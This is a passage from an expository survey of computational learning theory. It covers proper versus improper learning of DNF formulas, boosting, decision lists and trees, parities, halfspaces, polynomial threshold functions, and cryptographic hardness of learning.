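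Conversely, any 3-term DNF formula that fits the examples gives a valid colouring, in which each vertex is coloured according to a term that its positive example satisfies. If two vertices i and j have the same colour, their positive examples both satisfy the term for that colour, so that term cannot contain xᵢ or xⱼ. It cannot contain a negated variable either, because every variable is 1 in at least one of the two examples. The string with 0s only in positions i and j therefore satisfies the term too. If an edge joined i and j, this string would be a negative example, and the formula would not fit.

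Adding the edges 1–4 and 2–4 to the example joins every pair of vertices, so three colours are no longer enough. With only three terms, two of the four positive examples would have to satisfy the same term. Some negative example would then satisfy that term too, so no 3-term DNF formula fits the examples.

We can test whether a graph has a valid colouring by running the learner on examples drawn uniformly from the list, with ε smaller than one divided by the length of the list, so that even one mistake on the list would exceed ε. If a colouring exists, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner outputs a formula that fits every example, and the formula reveals the colouring. If no colouring exists, any formula the learner outputs will fail to fit at least one example.

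The distribution in this proof puts all its probability on a few inputs chosen to encode a graph. Pitt and Valiant noted that the class may still be learnable under more natural distributions.

They also proved that proper learning is hard even with two terms, using a colouring problem whose constraints can involve more than two vertices. For k ≥ 4, learning k-term DNF formulas is still hard when the hypothesis may have up to 2k − 3 terms. According to Servedio, later work showed that properly learning DNF formulas with no fixed number of terms is also impossible in polynomial time unless RP = NP.

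### Learning the same class with 3-CNF formulas

The hardness disappears if the learner may output a different kind of formula. A clause is an OR of literals, and a 3-CNF formula is an AND of clauses with at most three literals each. Every 3-term DNF formula is equivalent to a 3-CNF formula with one clause for each way of picking a literal from every term. For example,

(x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄) ∨ x₅

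is equivalent to

(x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₅) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₅) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅).

The learner treats each possible clause as a new variable, a technique called feature expansion. With 20 original variables, there are 9,920 clauses of at most three literals. The target is a conjunction of some of these new variables, so the elimination algorithm for conjunctions can learn it by deleting clauses instead of literals. The number of clauses grows as n³, so the running time is polynomial. For k terms, the same method takes n^(O(k)) time, which Servedio notes is still the best running time known for constant k.

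On the four-vertex graph, the elimination algorithm keeps every clause of the form xᵢ ∨ xⱼ, because no positive example has two 0s. Together these clauses reject every string with two or more 0s, so the hypothesis fits all eight examples. It would still fit if edges 1–4 and 2–4 were added, even though the graph would then have no valid colouring. An improper learner can therefore fit the examples without determining whether the graph has a valid colouring.

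Boolean threshold functions are another class with this property. Such a function outputs 1 when at least k of a chosen set of bits are 1, so it is a halfspace whose weights are all 0 or 1. Pitt and Valiant proved that learning these functions properly is hard, but a learner that may use any weights can find a consistent halfspace efficiently by linear programming. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about small neural networks. Deciding whether a certain network with three computing units can fit a set of examples is NP-hard, but this does not rule out efficient learning with some other predictor.

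A larger hypothesis class does not always make learning easier. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) gives a hardness result for learning negation-free formulas that holds even when the learner may output negation-free circuits. But a hardness result for one form of hypothesis leaves open whether learning is feasible with another, as Kearns and Valiant observed in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*. Proofs that cover every form of hypothesis usually rest on cryptographic assumptions.

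### Why feature expansion needs a distribution-free learner

Feature expansion changes the distribution of the inputs. Even if the 20 original bits are independent and uniform, the 9,920 new ones are neither. They are not uniform because a clause with three literals is true with probability 7/8, and they are not independent because every clause that contains x₁ is 1 whenever x₁ is 1. The elimination algorithm still works because its guarantee holds for every distribution.

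A conjunction learner designed for uniform bits could fail on the expanded variables. The AND of 19 different variables is true with probability only 2⁻¹⁹ on a uniform input, so such a learner could answer no on every input whenever the target has 19 variables. After expansion, the 19 variables might be the clauses x₁ ∨ x₂, x₁ ∨ x₃, …, x₁ ∨ x₂₀. Their conjunction is true whenever x₁ = 1, so answering no on every input would be wrong about half the time. Learning 3-term DNF formulas therefore requires a conjunction learner that can handle other distributions, even when the original inputs are uniform.

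### Paying for speed with examples

The 3-CNF learner saves time but has a weaker guarantee on sample size. There are 2⁹⁹²⁰ possible conjunctions of the clauses, so the counting bound gives about 68,800 examples, compared with 689 for a learner that finds a consistent 3-term DNF formula. These are upper bounds, so the real difference could be smaller.

Blanc and colleagues constructed classes where, under a standard assumption, a fast learner must use many more examples than a slow one. Each concept corresponds to a Boolean formula φ with n variables. To define it, they take the first assignment of values that makes φ true, or all zeros if there is none, and encode it with an error-correcting code. On the input (φ, i), the concept outputs the i-th bit of the encoded assignment. On inputs with any other formula, it outputs 0.

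The VC dimension of this class is 1. If two inputs name different formulas, no concept labels both 1. If they name the same formula, only one concept can label either of them 1, so the class produces at most two labelings of the pair.

A single example labeled 1 reveals φ, and a learner with unlimited time can then find a by trying all 2ⁿ assignments. A fast learner can instead collect a number of examples proportional to n, until it has seen most of the encoded bits. Any learner that used far fewer examples and still ran quickly could be turned into an algorithm for finding a. The algorithm would try all 2^s possible labelings of the learner's s examples, run the learner on each, decode its hypothesis into an assignment and check whether the assignment makes φ true.

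The randomized exponential time hypothesis is that even randomized algorithms need time exponential in n to decide whether such an assignment exists. If it is true, there is a constant c > 0 such that every learner using at most cn examples takes exponential time, although a constant number of examples would be enough with unlimited time.

### Raising confidence by repetition

Suppose a learner reaches error ε/4, but only with probability one half. A construction from Haussler and colleagues runs the learner several times on fresh examples, compares the resulting hypotheses on a separate test sample, and outputs the one with the fewest mistakes.

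With ε = 0.1 and δ equal to one in a million, 21 runs and 1,800 test examples are enough. The chance that all 21 runs fail is 2⁻²¹, less than half of δ. A hypothesis with error at most 0.025 should make at most about 45 mistakes on the test sample, and one with error above 0.1 should make more than 180. Standard bounds on random sampling show that the chance of a bad hypothesis winning the comparison is also less than half of δ.

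Both the number of runs and the size of the test sample grow only with log(1/δ). Every run draws from the original D, so repetition works just as well for a learner designed for a single known distribution.

### Boosting a weak learner

Repetition does not raise accuracy in the same way. A learner whose hypotheses have error 0.4 may return the same hypothesis on every run, and a majority vote among identical hypotheses still has error 0.4.

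A weak learner is an efficient learner whose error may be only slightly below one half, but must be below it by at least 1/p for some polynomial p in n and the size of the target. Kearns and Valiant asked whether every class with a weak learner also has an efficient learner that reaches any desired error ε. Schapire proved that every such class does in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990). One round of his method has four steps.

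1. Train the weak learner on D to get a hypothesis h₁.
2. Train it on a new distribution D₂ to get h₂. To produce each example from D₂, toss a coin, then draw from D until h₁ is right if the coin lands heads, or until h₁ is wrong if it lands tails.
3. Train it on a distribution D₃ to get h₃. To produce each example from D₃, draw from D until h₁ and h₂ disagree.
4. Output the majority vote of h₁, h₂ and h₃.

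Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs and the weak learner always has error 0.4. Then h₁ is wrong on 400 inputs and right on 600. D₂ gives each of these groups a total probability of one half. For example, h₂ could be wrong on 40 percent of each group.

| | h₂ right | h₂ wrong |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ right | 360 | 240 |
| h₁ wrong | 240 | 160 |

The two hypotheses disagree on 480 inputs, and h₃ is wrong on 40 percent of these, or 192. The majority vote is wrong on those 192 inputs and on the 160 where h₁ and h₂ are both wrong. That makes 352, so one round lowers the error from 0.4 to 0.352.

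The result is the same however h₂ divides its mistakes between the two groups. It could be wrong on 320 of the inputs that h₁ gets wrong and on none of the others. The two would then disagree on only 80 inputs, h₃ would be wrong on 32 of these, and the total would again be 320 + 32 = 352. In general, if each hypothesis has error a on its own distribution, the vote has error

3a² − 2a³.

To lower the error further, the method replaces the weak learner with a whole round, so that each of the three hypotheses is itself a majority vote. Starting from 0.4, the error falls to 0.352, 0.284, 0.197, 0.101, 0.028 and 0.002 over six levels, which use 3⁶ = 729 weak hypotheses.

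The weak learner has to succeed on D₂ and D₃ as well as on D. Under D₂, h₁ is right exactly half the time, so a learner that must do better cannot return h₁ again. A learner with a guarantee only for D could return h₁ again, and the vote would then be no better than h₁. Nobody can list the required distributions in advance, since they depend on the target and on the earlier hypotheses, and deeper levels of the recursion reweight D repeatedly. Schapire's theorem therefore relies on the distribution-free requirement, and the equivalence of weak and strong learning can fail under a fixed distribution.

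The learner also needs to produce these examples in a reasonable time. If h₁ is almost always right, waiting for one of its mistakes could take a very long time, so the algorithm first estimates the error of h₁ and stops if it is small enough. It makes a similar check on h₂. With both checks, each simulated example takes at most 4/ε draws on average from the distribution at the level above.

In *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority* (1990), Freund gave a method that combines the smallest possible number of weak hypotheses. AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997, became the best-known boosting algorithm in practice.

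Schapire showed that boosting also keeps hypotheses small, so every efficiently learnable class has a learner whose hypothesis size grows only polynomially with log(1/ε). Suppose D is uniform on all n-bit strings and ε is just below 2⁻ⁿ. A hypothesis with error at most ε must then be right on every input. Its size is still polynomial in n, because log(1/ε) is only about n. Every concept in an efficiently learnable class therefore has a polynomial-size circuit that computes it exactly.

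The equivalence of weak and strong learning does not extend to proper learners, because a majority vote of three formulas usually has a different form from the formulas. Schapire's example is k-term DNF. A 3-term DNF target is equivalent to a 3-CNF formula, and every negative input makes at least one of that formula's clauses false. With 20 variables there are at most 9,920 clauses, so one of them is false on at least 1/9,920 of the negative inputs, weighted by probability, and true on all the positive ones. If positive and negative examples are equally common, this clause has an error of at most about 1/2 − 1/20,000. The clause is itself a 3-term DNF formula with one literal in each term, and a learner can find one nearly as good by trying every possible clause. If one kind of example is more common, always predicting that kind is better than guessing.

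Proper weak learning of 3-term DNF formulas is therefore easy, but proper learning to arbitrary accuracy is NP-hard. Efficient learners with restricted hypotheses may not achieve even a constant advantage over guessing. Servedio cites a 2008 result that for any constant k, no efficient learner restricted to k-term DNF hypotheses can learn 2-term DNF formulas to accuracy 1/2 + 1/k unless RP = NP.

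## Which classes can be learned efficiently under every distribution?

Most distribution-free algorithms work by finding a hypothesis that fits the sample. If the hypothesis class is small enough, the sample-size bounds hold for every distribution D, so the remaining problem is to search for a hypothesis that fits a finite list of labeled inputs. Servedio surveys the techniques for solving this problem, most of which date from the 1980s.

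### Decision lists

A decision list is a chain of rules of the form "if this literal is true, give this answer, otherwise go on to the next rule," with a default answer at the end. Ronald Rivest introduced the class in 1987, along with a greedy learning algorithm. The learner looks for a literal such that the examples where it is true all have the same label. It makes that literal and label its first rule, deletes the examples the rule covers, and repeats on the rest. When all the remaining examples have the same label, that label becomes the default.

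Suppose the sample is 100 (yes), 111 (no), 011 (yes) and 001 (no). The learner must start with the literal ¬x₃, which is true only in 100, so the first rule is "if ¬x₃, yes." Among the other three examples, x₁ is true only in 111, which gives "if x₁, no." That leaves 011 and 001, and the list ends with "if x₂, yes, otherwise no."

If some decision list fits the sample, the learner can always find a next rule while examples remain. It can use the first rule in that list that applies to any remaining example. No earlier rule applies to the remaining examples, so all those that satisfy this rule's literal have the same label. If the learner chooses a different valid rule, it can still continue, because the list fits whatever examples are left.

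A decision list never needs to test a variable twice, so there are at most 2 · 4ⁿ · n! different lists on n variables. By the counting bound, about 740 examples are enough for 20 variables with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

In a k-decision list, each condition can be a conjunction of up to k literals. With feature expansion, the same algorithm learns these lists in n^(O(k)) time. The class includes every DNF formula with at most k literals in each term (k-DNF). For fixed k, the VC dimension of k-DNF grows as n^k, so no learner can be much faster.

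### Decision trees

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler's 1989 algorithm for decision trees uses a measure called rank. A leaf has rank 0. If the two subtrees below a question have different ranks, the tree's rank is the larger one, and if their ranks are equal, the tree's rank is one more than theirs. A decision list is a tree of rank 1, since every question leads directly to an answer on at least one side. The tree "if x₁ = 1, answer x₂; otherwise answer x₃" has rank 2. Raising the rank by one requires two subtrees of equal rank, so a tree of rank r has at least 2^r leaves, and a tree with s leaves has rank at most log₂ s.

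To find a tree of rank at most r that fits a sample, the algorithm takes each variable in turn, splits the sample by that variable's value, and searches each part for a tree of rank at most r − 1.

- If both searches succeed, it joins the two trees under a question about the variable.
- If only one succeeds, it searches the other part for a tree of rank at most r. If that fails too, it gives up on the whole sample.
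- If neither succeeds, it tries the next variable.

Giving up in the second case is safe, because a tree that fits the whole sample also fits every part of it. The algorithm also cannot run out of variables if a suitable tree exists. At least one of the subtrees below that tree's first question has rank at most r − 1, so at least one search succeeds for the variable that question tests.

With m examples, the running time is at most about m(n + 1)^(2r). For trees with s leaves, this is n^(O(log s)). With 100 variables and rank 2, the bound is about 10⁸ steps per example. Trees of rank at most 2 include every tree with fewer than eight leaves and some much larger ones.

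Avrim Blum later noticed that Rivest's algorithm achieves the same running time. If we start at the top of a tree of rank r and always move to the subtree of lower rank, we reach a leaf after at most r questions. The answers form a conjunction of at most r literals, which can be the first condition in a decision list. Removing that leaf and repeating turns the tree into an r-decision list.

Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm can output a tree much larger than the target, with up to n^(O(log s)) leaves. According to *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024), the only known way to guarantee a tree no larger than the target takes 2^(O(n)) time.

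For targets with n leaves, n^(O(log n)) is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, still gives the 1989 bound as the best known and shows that it is close to optimal under an assumption from lattice cryptography. The same is true of the n^(O(k)) time it takes to learn k-juntas by trying every set of k variables.

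Some earlier evidence against faster algorithms no longer holds. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024) proved that a learner that outputs trees and runs in n^(o(log n)) time would refute a strengthened form of the exponential time hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the hypothesis is false even in its original form. Blanc and colleagues derived a trade-off between examples and time from the randomized form of the hypothesis, so that trade-off is no longer supported either.

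### Parities

To learn a parity, let aᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the parity and 0 otherwise. Each example is then a linear equation in the unknowns a₁, …, aₙ, with arithmetic modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. The table gives four examples of a parity on four bits.

| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | yes | a₁ + a₂ = 1 |
| 1110 | no | a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0 |
| 1101 | yes | a₁ + a₂ + a₄ = 1 |
| 0111 | yes | a₂ + a₃ + a₄ = 1 |

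Adding the first equation to the second gives a₃ = 1, and adding it to the third gives a₄ = 0. The fourth equation then becomes a₂ + 1 = 1, so a₂ = 0, and the first gives a₁ = 1. The target is the parity of bits 1 and 3.

This method, Gaussian elimination, takes polynomial time for any number of equations. There are 2ⁿ parities, so for 20 bits the counting bound gives 169 examples at the same ε and δ. Under some distributions the equations never have a unique solution. For example, if x₁ always equals x₂, the learner cannot tell from any sample which of the two bits the parity contains. Any solution will do, because the possible parities also agree on future inputs.

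Feature expansion extends the method to polynomials of degree k modulo 2, in time n^(O(k)). A related algorithm learns rules that label an input positive when several parities are all even. Under such a rule, adding two positive inputs bit by bit modulo 2 gives another positive input. The learner labels an input positive only if it is a sum of positive examples it has seen, so it never labels a negative input positive.

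Gaussian elimination works only if every label is correct. One wrong label makes one equation false, and elimination spreads the mistake by adding that equation to others.

### Halfspaces

For halfspaces, each example gives a linear inequality in the unknown weights. If the point (2, −1) is labeled positive, the weights must satisfy w₀ + 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0, and a negative example reverses the inequality. Finding weights that satisfy all the inequalities is a linear programming problem, which is solvable in polynomial time. Blumer and colleagues combined this with the VC dimension of n + 1 to show that halfspaces are efficiently learnable under every distribution.

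The perceptron, an algorithm from around 1960, starts with any weights and adjusts them after each mistake. It is fast when every example lies well away from the boundary, which is called having a large margin. But a distribution can put examples extremely close to the boundary, and the perceptron may then need exponentially many adjustments. This can happen even on n-bit strings, because some halfspaces require integer weights as large as 2^(Ω(n log n)). Linear programming still takes polynomial time because its running time depends on the number of digits in the weights.

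### Polynomial threshold functions

A polynomial threshold function of degree d outputs yes when a polynomial of degree d is positive. For example, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 1/2 is positive exactly when one of the two bits is 1 and the other is 0, which no halfspace can express. If we treat each product of at most d variables as a new variable, the polynomial becomes linear and the rule becomes a halfspace. With 100 variables and degree 3, this gives 166,750 new variables. We can then learn the class by linear programming in time n^(O(d)), and its VC dimension is also at most n^(O(d)).

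To learn some other class, it is therefore enough to prove that every concept in it is the sign of a low-degree polynomial. This is a statement about the concepts alone, with no distribution in it. For decision lists the proof is short, because the coefficients can make each rule outweigh all the later ones. The list in the example above answers yes exactly when

8(1 − x₃) − 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 > 0.

Similarly, a k-decision list is a polynomial threshold function of degree k, and a decision tree with s leaves is a polynomial threshold function of degree at most log₂ s.

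A term of a DNF formula equals the product of its literals, with 1 − xᵢ in place of ¬xᵢ. The formula is true when the sum of these products is more than 1/2. The degree of this sum is the number of literals in the longest term, which can be up to n. Learning would then take 2^(O(n)) time, no better than going through all 2ⁿ inputs.

Adam Klivans and Servedio proved in the early 2000s that every DNF formula with s terms has a polynomial of much lower degree, O(n^(1/3) log s). Their construction handles long and short terms differently.

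1. Call a term long if it has more than t literals. Since there are only 2n literals, some literal occurs in at least a fraction t/2n of the long terms. Build a decision tree that asks about this literal first. On the branch where the literal is false, all those terms disappear. Repeat this on both branches until no long terms remain. No path contains more than about (2n/t) ln s false branches, and this number also limits the rank of the tree. Each leaf holds a DNF formula with short terms instead of a yes or no.
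2. Replace each short term with a Chebyshev polynomial, which stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 and grows very fast outside it. A suitably scaled one of degree about √t, applied to the number of true literals in the term, lies between −1 and 1 when the term is false and is at least 2 when it is true. Ten is a high enough degree for a term with 100 literals. Raising the polynomial to the power log₂(2s), rounded up, increases the value of a true term to at least 2s and leaves false terms between −1 and 1. The sum over all the terms is then at most s when the formula is false and at least s + 1 when it is true.
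3. Turn the tree into a decision list, and put the polynomials from step 2 in place of the answers. As in any decision list, large coefficients make each rule outweigh the later ones.

The final polynomial has degree at most about (n/t) log s + √t log s. The best choice is t = n^(2/3), which makes n/t and √t equal and gives a bound of about n^(1/3) log s. With a million variables, for example, t is 10,000, and n/t and √t are both 100.

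DNF formulas with polynomially many terms are therefore learnable in time 2^(Õ(n^(1/3))), where the tilde hides powers of log n. Nader Bshouty published the first algorithm to learn such formulas in less than exponential time in 1996, with an exponent of about √n. Klivans and Servedio's bound is still the best known.

The table shows the degree that several classes need.

| Class | Degree |
|---|---|
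| k-DNF formulas | at most k |
| Decision trees with s leaves | at most log₂ s |
| DNF formulas with s terms | O(n^(1/3) log s) |
| Formulas of AND, OR and NOT with s leaves | O(√s) |
| Intersections of k halfspaces with total weight W | O(k log k log W) and O(√W log k) |
| Parity of n bits | n |
| Intersections of two arbitrary halfspaces | up to a constant times n |

An intersection of halfspaces is true on an input when every halfspace is. The weights of a halfspace must be integers, and its total weight is the sum of their absolute values. The bound for AND, OR and NOT formulas comes from quantum computing. If a quantum algorithm queries its input q times, its probability of outputting yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2q in the input bits, so quantum algorithms that evaluate formulas with few queries yield low-degree polynomials.

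### Where the polynomial method fails

In the 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a polynomial whose sign gives the parity of n bits must have degree at least n. Suppose a polynomial of degree d is positive on strings with an odd number of 1s and negative on the others. Averaging it over all orderings of the bits gives a polynomial of degree at most d in the number of 1s. As that number goes from 0 to n, the polynomial's value changes sign n times, so it has at least n roots and d must be at least n.

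A high degree rules out the polynomial method but not other algorithms. Gaussian elimination, for example, learns parities easily despite their high degree. Minsky and Papert also found a DNF formula with about n^(1/3) terms that needs a degree of order n^(1/3). Klivans and Servedio's result is therefore nearly the best possible for the polynomial method, and a much faster DNF learner would need a different approach.

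For intersections of two halfspaces, the method works when the weights are small. Write +1 for yes and −1 for no, and suppose the fractions p₁/q₁ and p₂/q₂, with positive denominators, approximate the two answers with errors that add up to less than 1. Then both answers are yes exactly when

p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ − 1 > 0.

Multiplying by q₁q₂ turns the left side into a polynomial. If the total weights are at most n, fractions of degree O(log n) are accurate enough, and the running time is n^(O(log n)).

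With large weights, low-degree fractions may not exist. Sherstov (2009) proved in *Optimal Bounds for Sign-Representing the Intersection of Two Halfspaces by Polynomials* that some pairs of halfspaces on n-bit strings have intersections that can only be sign-represented by polynomials of degree proportional to n. A random construction produces such a pair with probability at least 1 − e^(−n/12). The polynomial method therefore takes 2^(Θ(n)) time for this class.

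### Learning functions of arbitrary halfspaces

A positive example of an intersection lies in both halfspaces, but the learner isn't told which halfspace a negative example falls outside. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. For decades, no known algorithm could learn the intersection of two arbitrary halfspaces in 2^(o(n)) time. This was true even for learning to an error of 1/n on uniformly random bit strings.

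*Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gives the first such algorithm, which takes 2^(Õ(√n)) time under every distribution. The algorithm looks for a region where one of the two halfspaces, h₁, is nearly constant, and it doesn't use polynomials. Adding a constant coordinate and rescaling lets us assume that both boundaries pass through the origin and that all examples have length 1. Let w be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary of h₁, so that h₁ accepts x when w·x is positive.

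1. The distribution may put almost all the examples extremely close to the boundary of h₁. A linear map called a Forster transform, followed by rescaling, spreads out at least 1/n of the sample. At least a fraction 1/(4n) of these points are then at a distance of 1/(2√n) or more from the boundary, wherever the boundary is. The map turns halfspaces into halfspaces, so an intersection of two halfspaces still fits the labels.
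2. The learner draws a random vector g, whose length is about 1, and hopes that w·g is at least 10β, where β = √(ln n)/n^(1/4). A typical value of w·g is only about 1/√n, so the learner has to try 2^(Õ(√n)) vectors.
3. For each g, it considers the region where g·x ≥ β. If w·g is large enough, a point that h₁ accepts by a margin of 1/(2√n) is at least n^(7/3) times as likely to fall in this region as a point that h₁ rejects. If enough points have that margin, h₁ accepts nearly all the points in the region.
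4. The labels in the region then depend almost entirely on the other halfspace, h₂. The learner takes n ln n examples from the region, fits a halfspace to them by linear programming, and uses it there. Everywhere else, it predicts the more common label.

If most points far from the boundary are on the side that h₁ rejects, the learner uses the opposite region, where g·x ≤ −β. Nearly every point there is labeled "no", so the learner does not need linear programming. The learner does not know w and cannot check whether g was a good choice, but it can test each resulting hypothesis on the sample.

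The region contains only about a 2^(−Õ(√n)) fraction of the sample, so the hypothesis is only slightly better than guessing. Boosting then raises the accuracy with overhead polynomial in 2^(Õ(√n)), and the Forster transform lets the weak learner work on the reweighted distributions.

The √n in the exponent comes from a trade-off in the choice of g. Finding a vector with w·g = a takes about e^(na²/2) attempts. Such a vector multiplies the probability that a point with w·x = 1/√n falls in the region by about e^(√n·a·β). If a and β are of similar size, this factor is a power of n when a² is about (ln n)/√n, and the number of attempts is then e^(O(√n ln n)). With the constants in the proof, the expected number of attempts is below 2ⁿ only when n exceeds about a million.

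The full theorem of Alman and colleagues covers any yes/no function of k halfspaces, with running time 2^(√n·(log n)^(O(k))). Fixing the halfspaces one after another does not work directly, because the region that fixes the second contains so few points that most of them may be exceptions to the first. But exceptions can be the majority only if many of them are unusually far from the boundary of the second halfspace. In that case the algorithm starts again from the second halfspace, where the larger margin makes the next random guess more effective. No margin can exceed 1, so the number of restarts is limited. The running time grows so quickly with k that the bound is worse than 2ⁿ once k is larger than about log n/log log n.

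*Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (Patel and Vempala, 2026) gives a faster algorithm for intersections of many halfspaces when every example has a margin of at least ρ. The learner takes many positive examples and a small number M of negative ones, then picks a random halfspace that accepts all the positive examples and rejects all the negative ones. At least one of the k target halfspaces rejects 1/k or more of the negative inputs, so it rejects all M negative examples with probability at least k^(−M). When it does, the margin ensures that nearby halfspaces also fit the examples. Halfspaces that reject almost no negative inputs rarely reject all M negative examples, so a random choice is probably a useful weak hypothesis. The best value of M is about √(n log(1/ρ)/log k), and the running time is 2^(O(√(n log(1/ρ) log k))), apart from factors polynomial in k, 1/ρ and 1/ε.

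A minimum margin is normally an assumption about D, but halfspaces on n-bit strings whose weights are integers of size at most W have a margin of at least 1/poly(n, W) under every distribution. The algorithm therefore learns intersections of k such halfspaces under every distribution, in time about 2^(O(√(n log(nW) log k))). It also learns DNF formulas, because the negation of a DNF formula with s terms is an intersection of s halfspaces with weights of 0, 1 and −1. For polynomially many terms, its exponent is about √n, which is larger than the n^(1/3) of Klivans and Servedio's algorithm. It is faster than theirs only when log s is larger than roughly n^(1/3).

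None of these methods has worked for circuits with one more layer of AND and OR gates than a DNF formula. Alexander Sherstov and Pei Wu showed in 2019 that such circuits can need polynomials of degree about √n, even when their size is polynomial. A degree of about √n would still allow an algorithm much faster than 2ⁿ, but as of November 2025 Servedio knew of none that takes 2^(o(n)) time.

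## Why do richer classes seem impossible to learn efficiently?

No known algorithm learns DNF formulas, intersections of halfspaces or Boolean circuits in polynomial time under every distribution. Strong evidence suggests that none exists, but all of it rests on unproven assumptions. These must be at least as strong as P ≠ NP, since P = NP would let a learner find a consistent hypothesis in polynomial time.

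The assumption RP ≠ NP is often enough to prove that a class is hard for proper learners. But a proof like the graph-colouring one for 3-term DNF formulas does not apply to learners that may output any hypothesis. Servedio calls hardness results that cover these learners representation-independent, and the known ones need stronger assumptions. P ≠ NP means only that every efficient algorithm for an NP-complete problem fails on some instances. The stronger assumptions state that efficient algorithms also fail on instances drawn at random.

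### Pseudorandom functions

Valiant pointed out in his 1984 paper that a pseudorandom function family must be hard to learn. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had only just developed the idea of such a family, which contains one function for each n-bit key. Anyone who has the key can compute the function with a polynomial-size circuit. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a random member of the family from a truly random function, whose value on each input is set by a separate coin flip. This holds even if the algorithm can ask for the function's value on any input it chooses.

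The difficulty is computational and doesn't come from the amount of data needed. With 100-bit keys, the family has 2¹⁰⁰ functions, so by the counting bound about 720 examples are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. But an efficient learner for the family could be used in the following test to distinguish its members from random functions.

1. Run the learner on the unknown function and take its hypothesis.
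2. Draw 100 new inputs at random and count how often the hypothesis agrees with the function.
3. Answer "pseudorandom" if it agrees more than 70 times, and "random" otherwise.

If the function belongs to the family, a hypothesis with error 0.1 agrees with it on about 90 of the 100 test inputs. If the function is truly random, the learner has seen its values on only a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ inputs. Those values contain no information about the rest, so any hypothesis agrees on about 50 of the test inputs. The test would therefore almost always be right when the learner succeeds, which contradicts the definition of the family.

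The new inputs in this test come from the uniform distribution, and the learner may use membership queries. Neither relaxation makes the class learnable, whatever form the hypothesis takes.

If there are any one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, then pseudorandom function families exist and polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently learnable. Stronger assumptions give the same conclusion for simpler circuits. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold assumed that it is hard to factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. They built pseudorandom functions from circuits only five layers deep, whose gates output the majority value of their inputs. Michael Kharitonov had shown in 1993 that if factoring these numbers is hard even for some subexponential-time algorithms, constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates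 are not learnable in polynomial time, even when the learner can make queries and the inputs are uniformly distributed.

This method can't show that DNF formulas are hard to learn. In the 1990s, Jeffrey Jackson found a polynomial-time algorithm that learns them under the uniform distribution with membership queries, so no family of polynomial-size DNF formulas is pseudorandom. Any proof that they are hard in the distribution-free model has to use a different distribution or rely on the learner not having membership queries.

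### Learning to decrypt

Kearns and Valiant based their hardness results on public-key encryption. In such a system, the recipient publishes a method for encrypting messages but keeps secret the information needed to decrypt them. An eavesdropper can encrypt messages of her own with the public method and collect as many pairs of encrypted and original messages as she likes. Each pair is a labeled example of the decryption function. If she could learn that function efficiently, she could read other people's messages. So if the system is secure, decryption must be hard to learn, even though anyone with the secret can compute it easily.

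Their method works for several encryption systems. One is a version of RSA that encrypts a number x by cubing it. The recipient picks two large primes p and q that each leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and publishes only N = pq. The encrypted message is y = x³ mod N, the remainder of x³ when divided by N. To decrypt it, the recipient computes yᵈ mod N, where

d = (2(p − 1)(q − 1) + 1)/3.

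This recovers x because yᵈ = x³ᵈ, and 3d is one more than a multiple of (p − 1)(q − 1). By Euler's theorem, raising x to the power (p − 1)(q − 1) gives 1 modulo N whenever x and N have no common factor.

For example, if p = 5 and q = 11, then N = 55 and d = 27. The sender encrypts the message 7 as 7³ mod 55 = 13, and the recipient computes 13²⁷ mod 55 to get 7 back. Anyone can factor 55, but when p and q are large random primes, we assume that no polynomial-time algorithm given only N and a random y can find the cube root of y modulo N, except with negligible probability.

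A concept gives a yes/no answer, so each one outputs a single bit of the cube root. Suppose N has 2,048 bits. The eavesdropper cubes random numbers to make examples and runs the learner once for each bit, with ε = 1/4,096. With probability at least one half, all 2,048 hypotheses are then correct on a new message, and together they decrypt it. An efficient learner would therefore break the encryption, so none exists if the assumption holds. By Schapire's boosting theorem, no efficient weak learner works under every distribution either.

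### Supplying the repeated squares

This argument proves that any class of circuits that can compute yᵈ mod N is hard to learn. The standard way to compute this power is to square y repeatedly and multiply some of the results. For a 2,048-bit N, this takes about 2,000 squarings, each depending on the one before, so the circuit is very deep.

Kearns and Valiant avoided the squarings by making their results part of the input. Instead of y alone, the learner receives

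y, y², y⁴, y⁸, … (all mod N).

In the small example, the input 13 becomes the list 13, 4, 16, 36, 31. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, the target only has to multiply the first, second, fourth and fifth numbers. Their product is 58,032, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 55.

The eavesdropper can compute the squares from y and N herself, so a learner for the longer inputs would still break the encryption. The longer input also makes the target function much simpler. Paul Beame, Stephen Cook and James Hoover had shown that circuits of depth O(log n) can multiply a list of numbers modulo N. A circuit of depth D can be rewritten as a formula with at most 2ᴰ leaves, so these circuits become formulas of polynomial size. Boolean formulas of polynomial size are therefore not efficiently learnable if the cube-root assumption holds. Kearns and Valiant also proved similar results for constant-depth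 circuits of majority gates, and for finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time and whose only memory is which of a limited number of states they are in.

Kearns and Valiant used feature expansion to prove hardness rather than to make learning easier. By simplifying the target, they showed that even the class containing the simpler target must be hard to learn.

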